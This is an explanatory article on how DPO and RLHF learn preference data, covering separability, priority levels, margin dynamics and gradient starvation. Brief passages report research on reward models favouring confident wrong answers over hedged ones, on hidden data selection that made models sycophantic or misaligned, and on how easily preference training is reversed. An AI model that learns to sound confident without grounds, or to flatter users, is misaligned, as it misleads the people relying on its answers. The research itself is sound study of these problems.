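# Which preferences DPO and RLHF learn first, and which they neglect

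## Preference pairs, DPO and RLHF, and what it means for answers to be separable

In preference training, developers teach a language model which answers people, or an AI judge standing in for them, prefer. The training data consists of preference pairs, each with one prompt and two answers, the better labelled "chosen" and the other "rejected". The two standard ways of training on such pairs are reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and direct preference optimization (DPO). A model learns some of the preferences in its data early, and others late, weakly or not at all. How well it learns a preference depends heavily on how easily it can tell the chosen answers from the rejected ones.

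The same dataset can contain both a conspicuous preference and a subtle one. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) introduced a widely used dataset of about 64,000 prompts, each answered by four models drawn at random from a pool of 17. GPT-4 scored every answer from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Honesty here includes expressing uncertainty where the model lacks knowledge. One prompt asks for the consensus on the best time of day to take vitamin D. For instruction-following, GPT-4 gave a two-sentence reply a 3 and commented that it lacked detail. A two-paragraph reply got a 4, with a milder version of the same criticism, and a long reply with a greeting and four numbered points got a 5.

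It is easy to see which of those replies are fuller. It is much harder to judge whether a "may" or a "varies" matches what is known about vitamin D, which the honesty score is meant to measure. Cui and colleagues averaged the four scores when they trained a reward model on the data, so a one-point gain in honesty raises the average by a quarter of a point, while a fuller answer that gains a point on both helpfulness and instruction-following raises it by half a point. Most users of the dataset then reduce it to pairs. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) describes the common recipe, which takes the top-scoring answer as chosen and one of the other three at random as rejected. The resulting label does not show which quality decided it, which leaves open whether a model trained on these pairs will first learn to prefer fuller answers or to admit uncertainty.

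### From comparisons to a trained model

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers. DPO and RLHF then both use a frozen copy of the SFT model as the reference model, against which they measure how much the model being trained has changed.

Judges disagree, so the standard account of their choices is a probabilistic one. On 400 test comparisons, Cui and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched an individual human annotator about 60% of the time, where chance would give 33%. The annotators matched each other slightly less often than that. The Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952, turns such comparisons into scores. Write x for the prompt, y_c for the chosen answer, y_r for the rejected one, and r(x, y) for the reward, a single number for how good answer y is. Then

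P(y_c beats y_r) = σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ converts any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The single number r has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* lists as one of the approach's weaknesses.

RLHF uses this model in two steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, gives the classic recipe. The developers take an SFT model, remove its last layer and train it to output one number per answer. This reward model learns by minimizing −log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r)), averaged over the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's reward above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model itself to

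maximize E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π(y|x) is the probability the model in training gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer. E is the average over prompts and over answers that the current model writes. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those same answers; it is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge. The positive number β sets how strongly the model is penalized for diverging from the reference model. The penalty exists because the reward model is reliable only on answers similar to those it learned from, and because without it the language model may end up producing only a few high-scoring answers.

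DPO drops the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the fact that the RLHF objective has a known best solution:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt x add up to one. Solving for the reward gives r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x). The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward Z(x) term cancels. What remains is the implicit reward, β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)): beta times the log of how much more likely an answer has become than it was under the reference model. The reward margin m is the implicit reward of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one, and the DPO loss for a pair is simply

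L = −log σ(m).

In theory, RLHF and DPO share an optimum, but they may learn preferences in a different order on the way to it. In *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback*, Im and Li (2024) expect similar effects under both methods but caution that their DPO results may not carry over to RLHF.

### One pair worked through DPO

Suppose β is 0.1, the value that *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports for its runs on UltraFeedback pairs. Partway through training, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref) might be +2 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one. The chosen answer is then about 7.4 times as likely as it was at the start, and the rejected one about a twentieth as likely. Multiplying the log-ratios by β gives implicit rewards of 0.2 and −0.3, so the margin is 0.5 and the loss is −log σ(0.5), or about 0.47.

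Before training, both log-ratios were 0, so the margin was 0 and the loss was 0.69. Since then, the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one have increased by a factor of almost 150, but the loss has fallen by less than a third.

Each training step follows the gradient of the loss, which Rafailov and colleagues write out as

∇L = −β · σ(−m) · [∇log π(y_c|x) − ∇log π(y_r|x)].

The bracketed term raises the probability of the chosen answer and lowers that of the rejected one. The factor σ(−m) in front scales the pair's effect on the model and shrinks as the margin m grows.

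| Reward margin m | Loss | Weight σ(−m) |
|---|---|---|
| −2 (pair ordered wrongly) | 2.13 | 0.88 |
| 0 (start of training) | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 (the worked pair) | 0.47 | 0.38 |
| 3 (pair well fitted) | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Pairs that the model already fits get less weight, which leaves more of each update to the pairs it has not yet fitted. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weight could cause the model to degenerate. But the weight applies to the pair as a whole, so training can still neglect one of the preferences the pair expresses. If the chosen answer is both fuller and more candid, and fullness alone has raised the margin to 3, then the pull towards candour has also fallen to a tenth of what it was at the start.

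*Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) makes this point precise for a simplified model in which an answer's log-probability is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of its features. The margin is then the sum of a core part, from features the label is meant to reward, and a spurious part, from features such as length that only predict the label. The loss depends only on this sum, so learning any feature that predicts the winner lowers the loss.

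The loss can also be the same whether the chosen answer has become more or less likely. Log-ratios of −1 and −6 give the same 0.5 as +2 and −3, but the −1 means that the chosen answer has become less likely than it was before training. Researchers call this drop likelihood displacement.

### Three measures of separability

Separability is how easily the model can distinguish chosen answers from rejected ones. Researchers measure it in several ways, and the results do not always agree.

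Before its final layer, a language model represents a text as a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Im and Li average the points for the preferred examples and those for the non-preferred ones, and call the distance between the two averages, ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖, distinguishability. They use a set of personas from Anthropic, each with 500 statements that fit the persona and 500 that do not, and train the model to answer Yes or No when asked whether it would say each statement. Classifying single statements is simpler than comparing two free-form answers. In Llama-2-7B, the two groups of statements were further apart for "agreeableness" than for "subscribes to total utilitarianism". In their theory, greater distance means faster learning.

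Another approach measures how accurately one feature of the text predicts the label, without looking inside the model. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) uses the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has more of a feature, so 0.5 means balance. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025) estimate how much a feature changes an answer's predicted chance of winning when length is held constant. In votes from the public site Chat Arena, Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type raises that chance by 19 percentage points. In HH-RLHF, Anthropic's human-labelled dialogue dataset, expressing uncertainty or deflecting lowers it by 14. They also distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure, which depend on how its paired answers differ, from the preferences its labels express. If both answers in every pair hedge equally, the labels contain no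 information about hedging, however much the annotators care about it.

A feature can be much more common in preferred answers than in rejected ones and still be a weak predictor of preference. In VLFeedback, a dataset of GPT-4V-rated answers about images, *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) counts 1.48 times as many hedges in preferred answers as in rejected ones of similar length. But 60.6% of the preferred answers contain a hedge, compared with 55.5% of the rejected ones. Someone who always picked the answer with a hedge, and guessed at random when both or neither had one, would be right between 52% and 53% of the time. Length can also be a weaker predictor than its reputation suggests. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) reports that chosen answers in HH-RLHF are only about 2.87 words longer on average, and that length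 alone does not separate them from the rejected ones.

The rating gap is the difference between the scores a judge gave the two answers. It measures how much better the judge thought one answer was, not whether the language model can detect the reason. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a reward model scored the chosen answer 6.2 points above the rejected one, while the language model's implicit reward for the chosen answer was 5.5 points lower than for the rejected one. The reward model was wrong, because the rejected answer was the correct one.

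That mismatch is no freak. Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Less is More*, compared the two kinds of margin across UltraFeedback and found only a weak correlation; pairs with strongly positive implicit margins included some that the external reward model ranked firmly the other way. Implicit margins from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and a 3-billion one, on the other hand, agreed closely. Two models of one family are thin evidence for a general rule, but they suggest that what a model finds easy is a fairly stable property of the data, and one that a judge's scores capture badly. (Both groups go on to build difficulty scores from these margins for choosing training pairs.)

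Hedging shows how the measures can disagree about a single preference. Suppose the answers in each pair are identical except that the chosen one opens with an admission of doubt. The judge may rate the chosen answer only a quarter of a point higher, even though the opening phrase predicts the label perfectly. The internal distance is probably large as well. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) took the difference between the average internal representations of hedged and direct versions of the same answers, much as Im and Li do, and got a single direction that captures a good deal of how reward models treat hedging. Removing that direction changed the scores of all five reward models they tested. So the wording of doubt is easy for a model to pick up. The hard part of UltraFeedback's honesty criterion is knowing when doubt is warranted, because a phrase that suits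 a shaky answer is a nuisance before a solid one.

Human intuition is a poor guide to how separable answers are. For Mistral-7B, Im and Li class willingness to make "acausal trades" with other AIs as one of the highly distinguishable personas. These are bargains between parties who cannot communicate and must each reason about what the other would do, an idea few people could explain. "Subscribes to average utilitarianism" is hardly more obscure, but it is among the less distinguishable personas.

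*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) used a model's probabilities to score how well pairs in an existing preference dataset agreed with a prompt describing a trait, then selected the pairs that agreed best. The selected pairs do not legibly express the trait, but training on them made models sycophantic or misaligned, including models other than the one used for scoring. A model can evidently learn a preference that a human reading the data would not see.

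### What it means to neglect a preference

A model may learn a preference late in training. The learned step is the training step after which the model reliably ranks a held-out pair correctly, and it may come after several times as many steps for a subtle preference as for a conspicuous one. Since developers usually stop after one or two passes through the data, the model may never learn a preference that it would have learned with more training.

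Even a low loss doesn't guarantee that the model will rank the chosen answer above the rejected one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes reward accuracy from ranking accuracy. Reward accuracy is the share of pairs with a positive margin, meaning that the chosen answer has gained on the rejected one since the start of training. Ranking accuracy is the share of pairs in which the model now gives the chosen answer at least as high a probability as the rejected one. In the worked pair, if the reference model's log-probability was 8 higher for the rejected answer than for the chosen one, and training has closed 5 of the 8, then the margin is 0.5 and the loss is 0.47, but the model is still about 20 times likelier to write the rejected answer.

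Chen and colleagues found that most preference-tuned models ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets, and that DPO rarely flipped a pair that the reference model had in the wrong order. They do not offer ranking accuracy as a measure of a model's quality, and it penalizes long answers because each added word lowers an answer's probability. Their results do show that any claim that a model has learned a preference should state how that was tested.

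Finally, the model may learn the preference backwards. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a blunt wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, whereas an honesty criterion should favor the hedged one. Adding a hedge to correct answers cut the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that a language model trained against such rewards has an incentive to sound confident whether or not it has grounds to.

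"Backwards" here means opposite to what the developers intended, and the cause may be the labels rather than the training. A model that learns from HH-RLHF to avoid expressing uncertainty has learned to match its labels. Training on VLFeedback would instead push it slightly towards hedging. More training may fix a preference the model is slow to learn, but if the labels favour the wrong answers, it will reinforce the error.

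## Why well-separated preferences are learned faster

The idea that DPO learns well-separated preferences first dates to 2024, when Im and Li published what they believe was the first theory of DPO's learning dynamics. They used the persona statements described above, which the model answers Yes or No, and began by training only the model's last layer. With that restriction, the first step of DPO is simple enough to work out by hand, and most of the effect already appears in that step.

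### The first step of DPO

The model represents a statement x internally as a vector g(x) with d entries. Its last layer has one weight vector for each word in the vocabulary, and a word's score is the dot product of its weight vector with g(x). DPO moves the weight vectors for Yes and No by equal amounts in opposite directions, so if the Yes vector changes by w in total, the No vector changes by −w. The reward margin is then 2β w·g(x) for a statement that fits the persona and −2β w·g(x) for one that does not.

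A gradient step with learning rate η adds this to w:

(ηβ/2) · [average of σ(−m) g(x) over fitting statements − average of σ(−m) g(x) over the others].

At the start every margin is zero, so every statement has a weight of 1/2. The halves come out of the averages, and the first step is

w = (ηβ/4) · b, where b = μ₊ − μ₋.

The length of b is the distinguishability.

Each fitting statement pulls the Yes vector towards its own representation, and each non-fitting statement pushes the vector away from its own. If the model represents both kinds of statement in nearly the same way, these updates nearly cancel and the vector hardly moves, but if the representations are far apart, the updates add up.

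Putting w back into the margin formula gives an average margin of (ηβ²/4)·‖b‖² after one step. The margin grows with the square of the distance, so a persona that is twice as distinguishable gains four times as much from its first step.

### Several behaviours in one dataset

Most preference datasets mix many behaviours, which all have to share one update. If each behaviour i has its own difference vector b_i and the same number of statements, the weights are still all one half at the first step, and w is proportional to b̄, the average of the b_i. The average margin of behaviour i becomes (ηβ²/4)·(b̄·b_i). Im and Li rescale this quantity and call it the priority level:

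P_i = (b̄·b_i) / (‖b̄‖ ‖b_*‖), where b_* is the longest of the b_i.

The denominator is the same for every behaviour, so only b̄·b_i decides which of them comes first.

Suppose behaviour 1 has b₁ = (4, 0) and behaviour 2 has b₂ = (0, 1), using two dimensions where real representations have thousands. The average is b̄ = (2, 0.5), so b̄·b₁ is 8 and b̄·b₂ is 0.5. The priority levels are about 0.97 and 0.06. Behaviour 1 is four times as distinguishable as behaviour 2 and improves sixteen times as much.

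If b₂ tilts away from b₁, to (−0.5, 1), the average becomes (1.75, 0.5), b̄·b₂ becomes −0.375, and the priority levels are about 0.96 and −0.05. A negative priority means that the first step makes behaviour 2 worse, in that its average margin drops below zero. When b₁ is four times as long as b₂, behaviour 2 has a negative priority at any angle above about 105°, which is only 15° past perpendicular.

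The same derivation works when behaviours have unequal shares of the data. If behaviour i supplies a share p_i of the statements, b̄ is the weighted average p₁b₁ + p₂b₂ + …. Developers can therefore, in principle, prioritise a subtle behaviour by giving it more of the data, but the share required can be large. In the perpendicular case, behaviour 2 would need 16/17 of the dataset, about 94%, to gain as much from the first step as behaviour 1. In the tilted case, it would need about 62% just to avoid getting worse.

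### What the theorems prove about later steps

After the first step, the weights begin to differ and the exact formula no longer holds, so Im and Li prove three theorems about later steps, still only for the last layer. They write the distinguishability as d^Δ, where a larger Δ means better-separated statements, and they set β = β′/√d.

Theorem 4.1 limits how far the last layer's weight matrix W can move. If the representations are not too long or too spread out, then with high probability, after t steps,

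‖W(t) − W(0)‖ ≤ 6β′ηt · d^(Δ−1/2).

The upper limit on how far the weights can move is proportional to both the number of steps and the distinguishability. The theorem therefore proves that the weights for poorly separated behaviours cannot move quickly. It does not prove that well-separated behaviours are learned quickly, because weights that never moved would also satisfy the limit. For anyone worried about neglect, the result about poorly separated behaviours is arguably the more useful one.

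Theorem 4.2 guarantees some progress. Let W_B be the model's initial decision boundary (its Yes vector minus its No vector), and let φ be the cosine similarity between W_B and μ₊ − μ₋, which would be 1 if the boundary already pointed in the right direction. Then after t steps the cosine similarity is at least

φ + (1 − 13d^(−v) − φ) · β′ηt · d^(Δ−1/2) / (8‖W_B‖ + 1/(24β′c)).

Here v increases as the statements of each kind cluster more tightly, and c is a constant that limits the length of the representations. The guaranteed progress is proportional to distinguishability, but the guarantee requires small variance and holds only for the first d^(1/2−Δ−v)/(72β′²ηc) steps.

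At the last permitted step, the formula gives a total gain of less than 0.007 in cosine similarity, if φ is not negative at the start. Distinguishability cancels out of this total, so it affects only how soon the gain arrives. The theorem shows that the boundary starts to turn the right way, and sooner for well-separated behaviours, but it does not show that the boundary ever gets close to the right direction.

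The proof also contains a lower bound on how far the weights move, with 1/16 in place of the 6 in theorem 4.1. The two bounds differ by a factor of 96, so they don't determine which of two behaviours is learned first if their distinguishability differs by less than that factor. The exact formula for the first step is much more precise.

Theorem 4.3 is about accuracy. Suppose at least p% of the statements lie on the correct side of the ideal boundary by a distance of at least

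2c · d^(Δ+v) · (576β′c‖W_B‖ + 3) / (3φd^v + 1 − 13d^(−v) − φ).

Then, if φ is not negative, the model classifies at least p% of them correctly after the number of steps just given. However, no statement can lie that far from the boundary. The proof measures the distance along the line from μ₋ to μ₊, so that distance cannot exceed the length of the statement's representation. The same proof limits that length to 2c·d^Δ, which is always less than the required distance. Slightly tighter geometry repairs the argument. If the boundary has reached a cosine similarity of S, a distance of √(1 − S²) times the representation's length is enough. For S = 0.5, that is still 87% of the length, which is a demanding requirement for real statements.

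### Tests on Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B

The experiments are better evidence than the last two theorems. Im and Li trained the last layer of Llama-2-7B on five personas, one at a time. From least to most distinguishable, they were "subscribes to average utilitarianism", a willingness to build an AI with different goals, a liking for keeping options open, a wish not to lose its memory, and "subscribes to Buddhism". Loss fell faster for the more distinguishable personas. The weights moved away from their starting point in a nearly straight line, and more steeply for the better-separated personas.

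Training only the last layer leaves the representations g(x) fixed, whereas ordinary fine-tuning changes them. The next runs therefore updated the whole model for one epoch (a single pass through the data) with β at 0.01. The ordering persisted on both the training set and held-out statements, and when β was varied from 0.001 to 1. Mistral-7B showed similar results.

To test priority levels, Im and Li trained a model on two personas at once. When the personas were "risk seeking" and one that only pretends to care about helping people, the priority gap was large, and the loss of the higher-priority persona fell much faster. When they were a desire to influence the world and "subscribes to Islam", the gap was small, and the two losses fell at almost the same rate. The same contrast appeared when they trained the full model, and again in Mistral-7B with other personas.

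The statements about Buddhism were easier to learn than those about an AI having its memory erased, although developers presumably care more about their AI's attitude to memory erasure. Im and Li conclude that the preferences DPO prioritizes need not be the ones people would prioritize.

One weakness of comparing personas is that they differ in more than distinguishability. Im and Li avoid this in another experiment by holding the statements fixed. After DPO, the statements that fit a persona lie further from those that don't in the model's representations, and each group clusters more tightly. If separation sets the speed of learning, a model already trained with DPO should learn the opposite preference faster than the original model. When they flipped all the labels and trained both models, the loss fell faster in the one that had already been through DPO, for both average utilitarianism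 and Buddhism.

A repeat of this experiment on HH-RLHF, where the answers are free-form dialogue, trained only a small set of added weights. Within 100 steps of training on flipped labels, the aligned model's log-probability gap between preferred and non-preferred answers was back near the original model's. This is the most direct test of the theory, though the first round of DPO may have changed other things in the model besides the separation. The result is also worrying for safety, because it implies that preference training makes itself easier to reverse.

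The evidence is still narrow. Apart from the HH-RLHF check, every experiment uses one-word answers. The results are loss curves for a handful of personas, and no statistic measures how well distinguishability predicts learning speed across the whole collection. Training for a single epoch can show which persona is ahead at that point, but not whether the other would catch up later.

### How later theory changes the picture

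One-word answers may exaggerate the competition between behaviours. In a follow-up, Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, derive how training on pair i changes the margin of any other pair j. For answers of one word, the effect is proportional to

σ(−m_i) · [(y_c,j − y_r,j)·(y_c,i − y_r,i)] · [g(x_i)·g(x_j)],

where each y is a vector with a 1 in the position of its word and 0 everywhere else. The last bracket measures how similarly the model represents the two prompts. The middle one measures how far the answers overlap: it is 2 if both pairs prefer Yes to No, −2 if they prefer opposite answers, and 0 if they have no words in common. When every answer is Yes or No, every pair pushes on every other. Pairs whose answers have different words would leave each other alone, at least in the last layer.

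The follow-up also proves guarantees that hold after a limited number of training steps for datasets with many "concepts", such as personality traits and political views. Their conditions depend on how many concepts the dataset contains and how much the concepts' responses overlap in structure. More examples per concept shorten the training needed to reach a given loss. This fits the unequal-shares calculation above, in which preferences with more data got higher priority.

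The size of the first step depends on frequency as well as separation. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that one DPO step changes an answer's implicit reward in proportion to both how often the answer appears in the data and the gap between its true chance of winning its comparisons and the chance the model currently implies. Before training, the implied chance is 50% for every answer, so an answer that truly wins 95% of the time starts with a gap of 45 percentage points, and one that wins 55% of the time starts with a gap of 5. Other things being equal, the first step raises the clear winner's implicit reward nine times as much.

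Inconsistent labeling is a second reason for subtle preferences to lag. Judges who find a difference hard to see will label it inconsistently, so its win rates will be near 50% even if the model represents the two kinds of answer quite differently. Im and Li's personas have clean labels, so their experiments isolate the effect of representations.

Two further results agree in substance with Im and Li's, though they measure contrast by reward or predicted preference instead of the distance between averages. *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025) proves an upper limit on the DPO gradient for a prompt. The limit depends on preference variance, which measures how much the predicted preference varies between pairs of answers to that prompt, so prompts whose answers are all about equally good can produce only small updates. Like theorem 4.1, this limit rules out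 fast learning where contrast is low but doesn't guarantee it where contrast is high. *Reveal the Mystery of DPO* (Su, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) analyses convergence directly and finds that it is faster when the dataset contains more pairs with large, consistent reward differences.

### Whether slow means never

Slowly learned preferences have a chance to catch up if training continues, because the weight σ(−m) is larger for pairs with a smaller margin m. A pair with a margin of 3 has a weight of about 0.05, while a pair with a margin of 0.1 has a weight of about 0.48. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) adds that a larger β strengthens the push on pairs whose margin is still negative.

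It is possible to follow this to the end. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, treat training as a continuous process and solve for the margin of one pair in isolation. In the notation used here, a margin that starts at zero obeys

m + e^m = 1 + kt,

where t is training time and k is how strongly the margin responds to training. Early on, the margin rises in proportion to t. Later it grows only with the logarithm of t, ever more slowly but without a ceiling.

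The formula also applies to the two perpendicular behaviours above if each behaviour's statements cluster tightly around their averages. The response k then grows with the square of distinguishability and is 16 times larger for behaviour 1 than for behaviour 2. Suppose one pass through the data brings behaviour 1 to a margin of 3.

| Passes through the data | Margin, behaviour 1 | Margin, behaviour 2 | Weight, behaviour 1 | Weight, behaviour 2 |
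|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| 4 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 0.01 | 0.17 |
| 16 | 5.9 | 3.0 | 0.003 | 0.05 |

Behaviour 2 needs sixteen passes to reach the margin that behaviour 1 reaches in one. After the first pass, behaviour 2 has almost eight times the weight of behaviour 1 but only a sixteenth of the response, so behaviour 1's margin still grows faster. The gap between the margins never closes and eventually settles at log 16, about 2.8. This final gap hardly matters in practice, because a margin of 3 already corresponds to 95% confidence in the right answer. But a developer who stops after one or two passes gets the results at the top of the table, where behaviour 2 is still far behind.

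Real runs probably need fewer than sixteen passes. The calculation assumes plain gradient descent, but most developers use Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients and so keeps making progress when they become small. Xu and colleagues treat Adam as changing the speed at which the margin moves, but not the path it follows. A higher speed late in training would let the model learn behaviour 2 sooner, without changing the order in which it learns the behaviours.

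Work on convergence rates also suggests that DPO learns poorly separated preferences slowly, rather than never. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) proves that gradient descent on the DPO loss converges for a simple class of models with bounded weights. The proof relies on an inequality that keeps the gradient from vanishing while the loss is above its minimum, so training cannot stall before reaching it.

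*The Role of Preference Data and Unembeddings in the Convergence Rate* uses a model closer to a real last layer and proves that the learned reward differences converge to the true ones, with the error shrinking by at least a fixed fraction at every step. That fraction depends on how well the comparisons link the answers to one another and on the condition number of the prompt representations, which is high when they vary much more along some directions than along others. This generalizes Im and Li's effect because the poorly represented directions are learned slowest and determine how long convergence takes.

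That steady convergence is consistent with the slow logarithmic growth in Xu and colleagues' result because the two results concern different data. If the better answer wins every comparison, the loss has no minimum and the margin keeps growing slowly without limit. The margin can converge to a finite optimum when the better answer wins only some of the time, as in the Bradley-Terry model.

Some of the convergence proofs assume conditions that ordinary training runs don't meet. The best rate that Huang and colleagues derive needs a separate learning rate for each pair at each step, whereas a standard run uses one schedule for all pairs. Kim and colleagues analyze a simplified linear model in which training proceeds in rounds, each with fresh answers and a new reference model. Every component of the error shrinks by the same factor, so no preference lags behind another, but each round must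 reach its optimum on data that covers every possible answer. On this account, preferences are neglected because training stops early and the data has gaps, not because of the DPO objective itself.

*On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (Sasaki and Sato, 2026) measured when the catching up starts by adding up the gradient weight that each of 1,000 pairs received during training. If all pairs counted equally, the tenth with the most weight would hold 10% of the total. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-7B-Instruct, trained on UltraFeedback, that tenth held between 11% and 12% after one epoch, about 40% after two, and 44% to 52% after three. GPT-2 models took hundreds of epochs to show the same concentration.

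After one epoch, training had barely begun to favour the hard pairs, so Im and Li's starting assumption of equal weights was still nearly true. In runs this short, the first-step formula may describe training well past the first step. But this epoch had only 1,000 pairs. A pass through the roughly 60,000 prompts of UltraFeedback takes about sixty times as many steps at the same batch size, and the shift towards hard pairs could well happen during that pass.

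When hard pairs dominate the update, they can reduce the margins of easy pairs if the two sets pull the weights in opposing directions. Xu and colleagues call this margin collapse. On 50 hard mathematics examples they tracked, accuracy under standard DPO ranged from 82% to 98% across three runs, while a version with half the usual penalty on rejected answers averaged 97%. The problem did not appear on an easier set of mathematics questions, where every version that penalized rejected answers reached 100%.

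Wrong labels limit how large the margin can grow, however long training continues. Xu and colleagues show that if a fraction ε of the labels is flipped, the margin stops growing at log((1 − ε)/ε), which is about 2.9 for 5% wrong labels, 1.4 for 20%, and 0.4 for 40%. In their experiments the margin did level off, and at lower values with more noise, but the plateaus were about four times higher than the formula gives. Xu and colleagues account for the difference with one fitted constant.

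When applied to one preference at a time, the formula implies that a subtle preference with 40% wrong labels will stay weak no matter how long training lasts, because a margin of 0.4 means only 60% confidence.

A large model can also memorize individual pairs, including mislabelled ones. Sasaki and Sato's theory, unlike the formula, covers this case. It treats the model as linear in its weights and assumes that some setting of them fits every pair at once. Under those assumptions, the direction of the total update eventually depends only on the hardest pairs, those that stay closest to the boundary throughout training. Some of these will be subtle pairs with correct labels, as the catch-up argument predicts. Others will be hard because they are mislabelled, and their gradient weight is just as large.

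## When one pair differs in an obvious way and a subtle way at once

In the sixteen-pass calculation above, behaviour 2 eventually caught up because it had its own training examples, which kept a high weight until the model learned them. Most real preference pairs differ in more than one way, so a subtle preference often shares a pair's single weight with an obvious one. Learning the obvious preference shrinks that weight for both.

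### A worked example

Suppose the reward margin depends on just two features of the answers:

m = a · (subtle difference) + b · (conspicuous difference).

Both weights, a and b, include the factor β and start at zero. In every pair, the chosen answer scores 0.2 higher than the rejected one on the subtle feature. In 90% of pairs it also scores 1 higher on the conspicuous feature, and in the other 10%, the exceptions, it scores 1 lower. So the subtle feature always predicts the label, while the conspicuous one is wrong on the exceptions.

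All pairs count equally at the start, so the first step moves a and b in proportion to the average differences, which are 0.2 for the subtle feature and 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 for the obvious one. The weights are then in a ratio of 1 to 4. In a typical pair, the obvious difference is also five times as large as the subtle one, so their contributions to the margin are in a ratio of 1 to 20. In the exceptions, where the obvious feature favors the wrong answer, it outweighs the subtle feature and the model ranks the wrong answer first.

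With gradient descent on the whole dataset and a step size of 1, training continues like this:

| Steps | Subtle weight a | Conspicuous weight b | Margin, typical pair | Margin, exception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.42 | −0.38 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.65 | 1.77 | −1.53 |
| 20 | 1.01 | 1.92 | 2.12 | −1.72 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.75 | 2.5 | −1.0 |
| 250 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 0.0 |

By step 20, the weight σ(−m) of a typical pair has dropped from 0.50 to 0.11, and a is growing at only 36% of its initial speed. Nearly half of that growth comes from the exceptions, although they make up a tenth of the data. Their weight is still 0.85 because the model gets them wrong.

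The exceptions also limit b, the weight on the conspicuous feature. If the model had only this feature, the exceptions would act as 10% label noise, and b would stop at log 9, or about 2.2, by the formula given earlier. With both features, b peaks just below 2 and then declines. With unlimited training, it settles at about 1.1 while a, the weight on the subtle feature, keeps growing, so the model ends up relying almost entirely on the subtle feature.

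A developer watching only accuracy would probably conclude that the model had finished learning and stop long before that. Accuracy is 90% after the first step and still 90% just before step 250, when the model begins to rank the exceptions correctly. The loss is a better guide, since it falls from about 0.29 at step 20 to 0.12 at step 250.

Recovery requires some pairs in which the conspicuous feature does not favour the chosen answer. Without them, every gradient step would point in the same direction. The weights would then stay at a ratio of 1 to 5, and the contributions at 1 to 25, however long training lasted.

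### Gradient starvation in earlier deep learning

Image classifiers showed the same problem years before DPO existed. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for it. A feature that the network learns early removes the gradient needed to learn the others.

The paper proves a limit for a simple two-layer network. Every example of a class contains feature 1, a fraction λ of them also contain feature 2, and neither feature occurs outside the class. Training stops once the network is at least 1 − δ confident about every example in the class. Its confidence in an example with only feature 2 is then at most

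σ(λ · log((1 − δ)/δ)).

If a tenth of the examples contain feature 2 and training runs to 99% confidence, the limit is 61%. Continuing to 99.99% confidence raises the limit only to 72%, even though feature 2 identifies the class perfectly.

To test the idea, the researchers brightened all the dogs and darkened all the cats in photographs, then trained a standard network to tell them apart. It scored 100% on new photographs altered in the same way and 43.2% on unaltered ones, which is worse than guessing. The whiskers and ears were still in the training images, but the network had already reduced its loss by using brightness. This matches the case without exceptions, because the training set had no bright cats on which the shortcut would fail.

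*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) formally defines the phenomenon. Feature i starves feature j if strengthening i reduces the fully trained network's response to j. Pezeshki and colleagues prove that, in very wide networks that behave almost linearly, this happens when two features of unequal strength share training examples. Their loss is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the network's signed output, plus weight decay, a penalty on large weights. The first term has exactly the same form as the DPO loss.

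In this result, the weaker feature is still neglected at the end of training, whereas in the worked example it recovers. Weight decay explains much of the difference. A feature that differs by 0.2 needs five times the weight of one that differs by 1 to produce the same margin, and the penalty grows with the square of the weight. Once the strong feature has removed most of the loss, a large weight on the weak one raises the penalty more than it lowers the loss.

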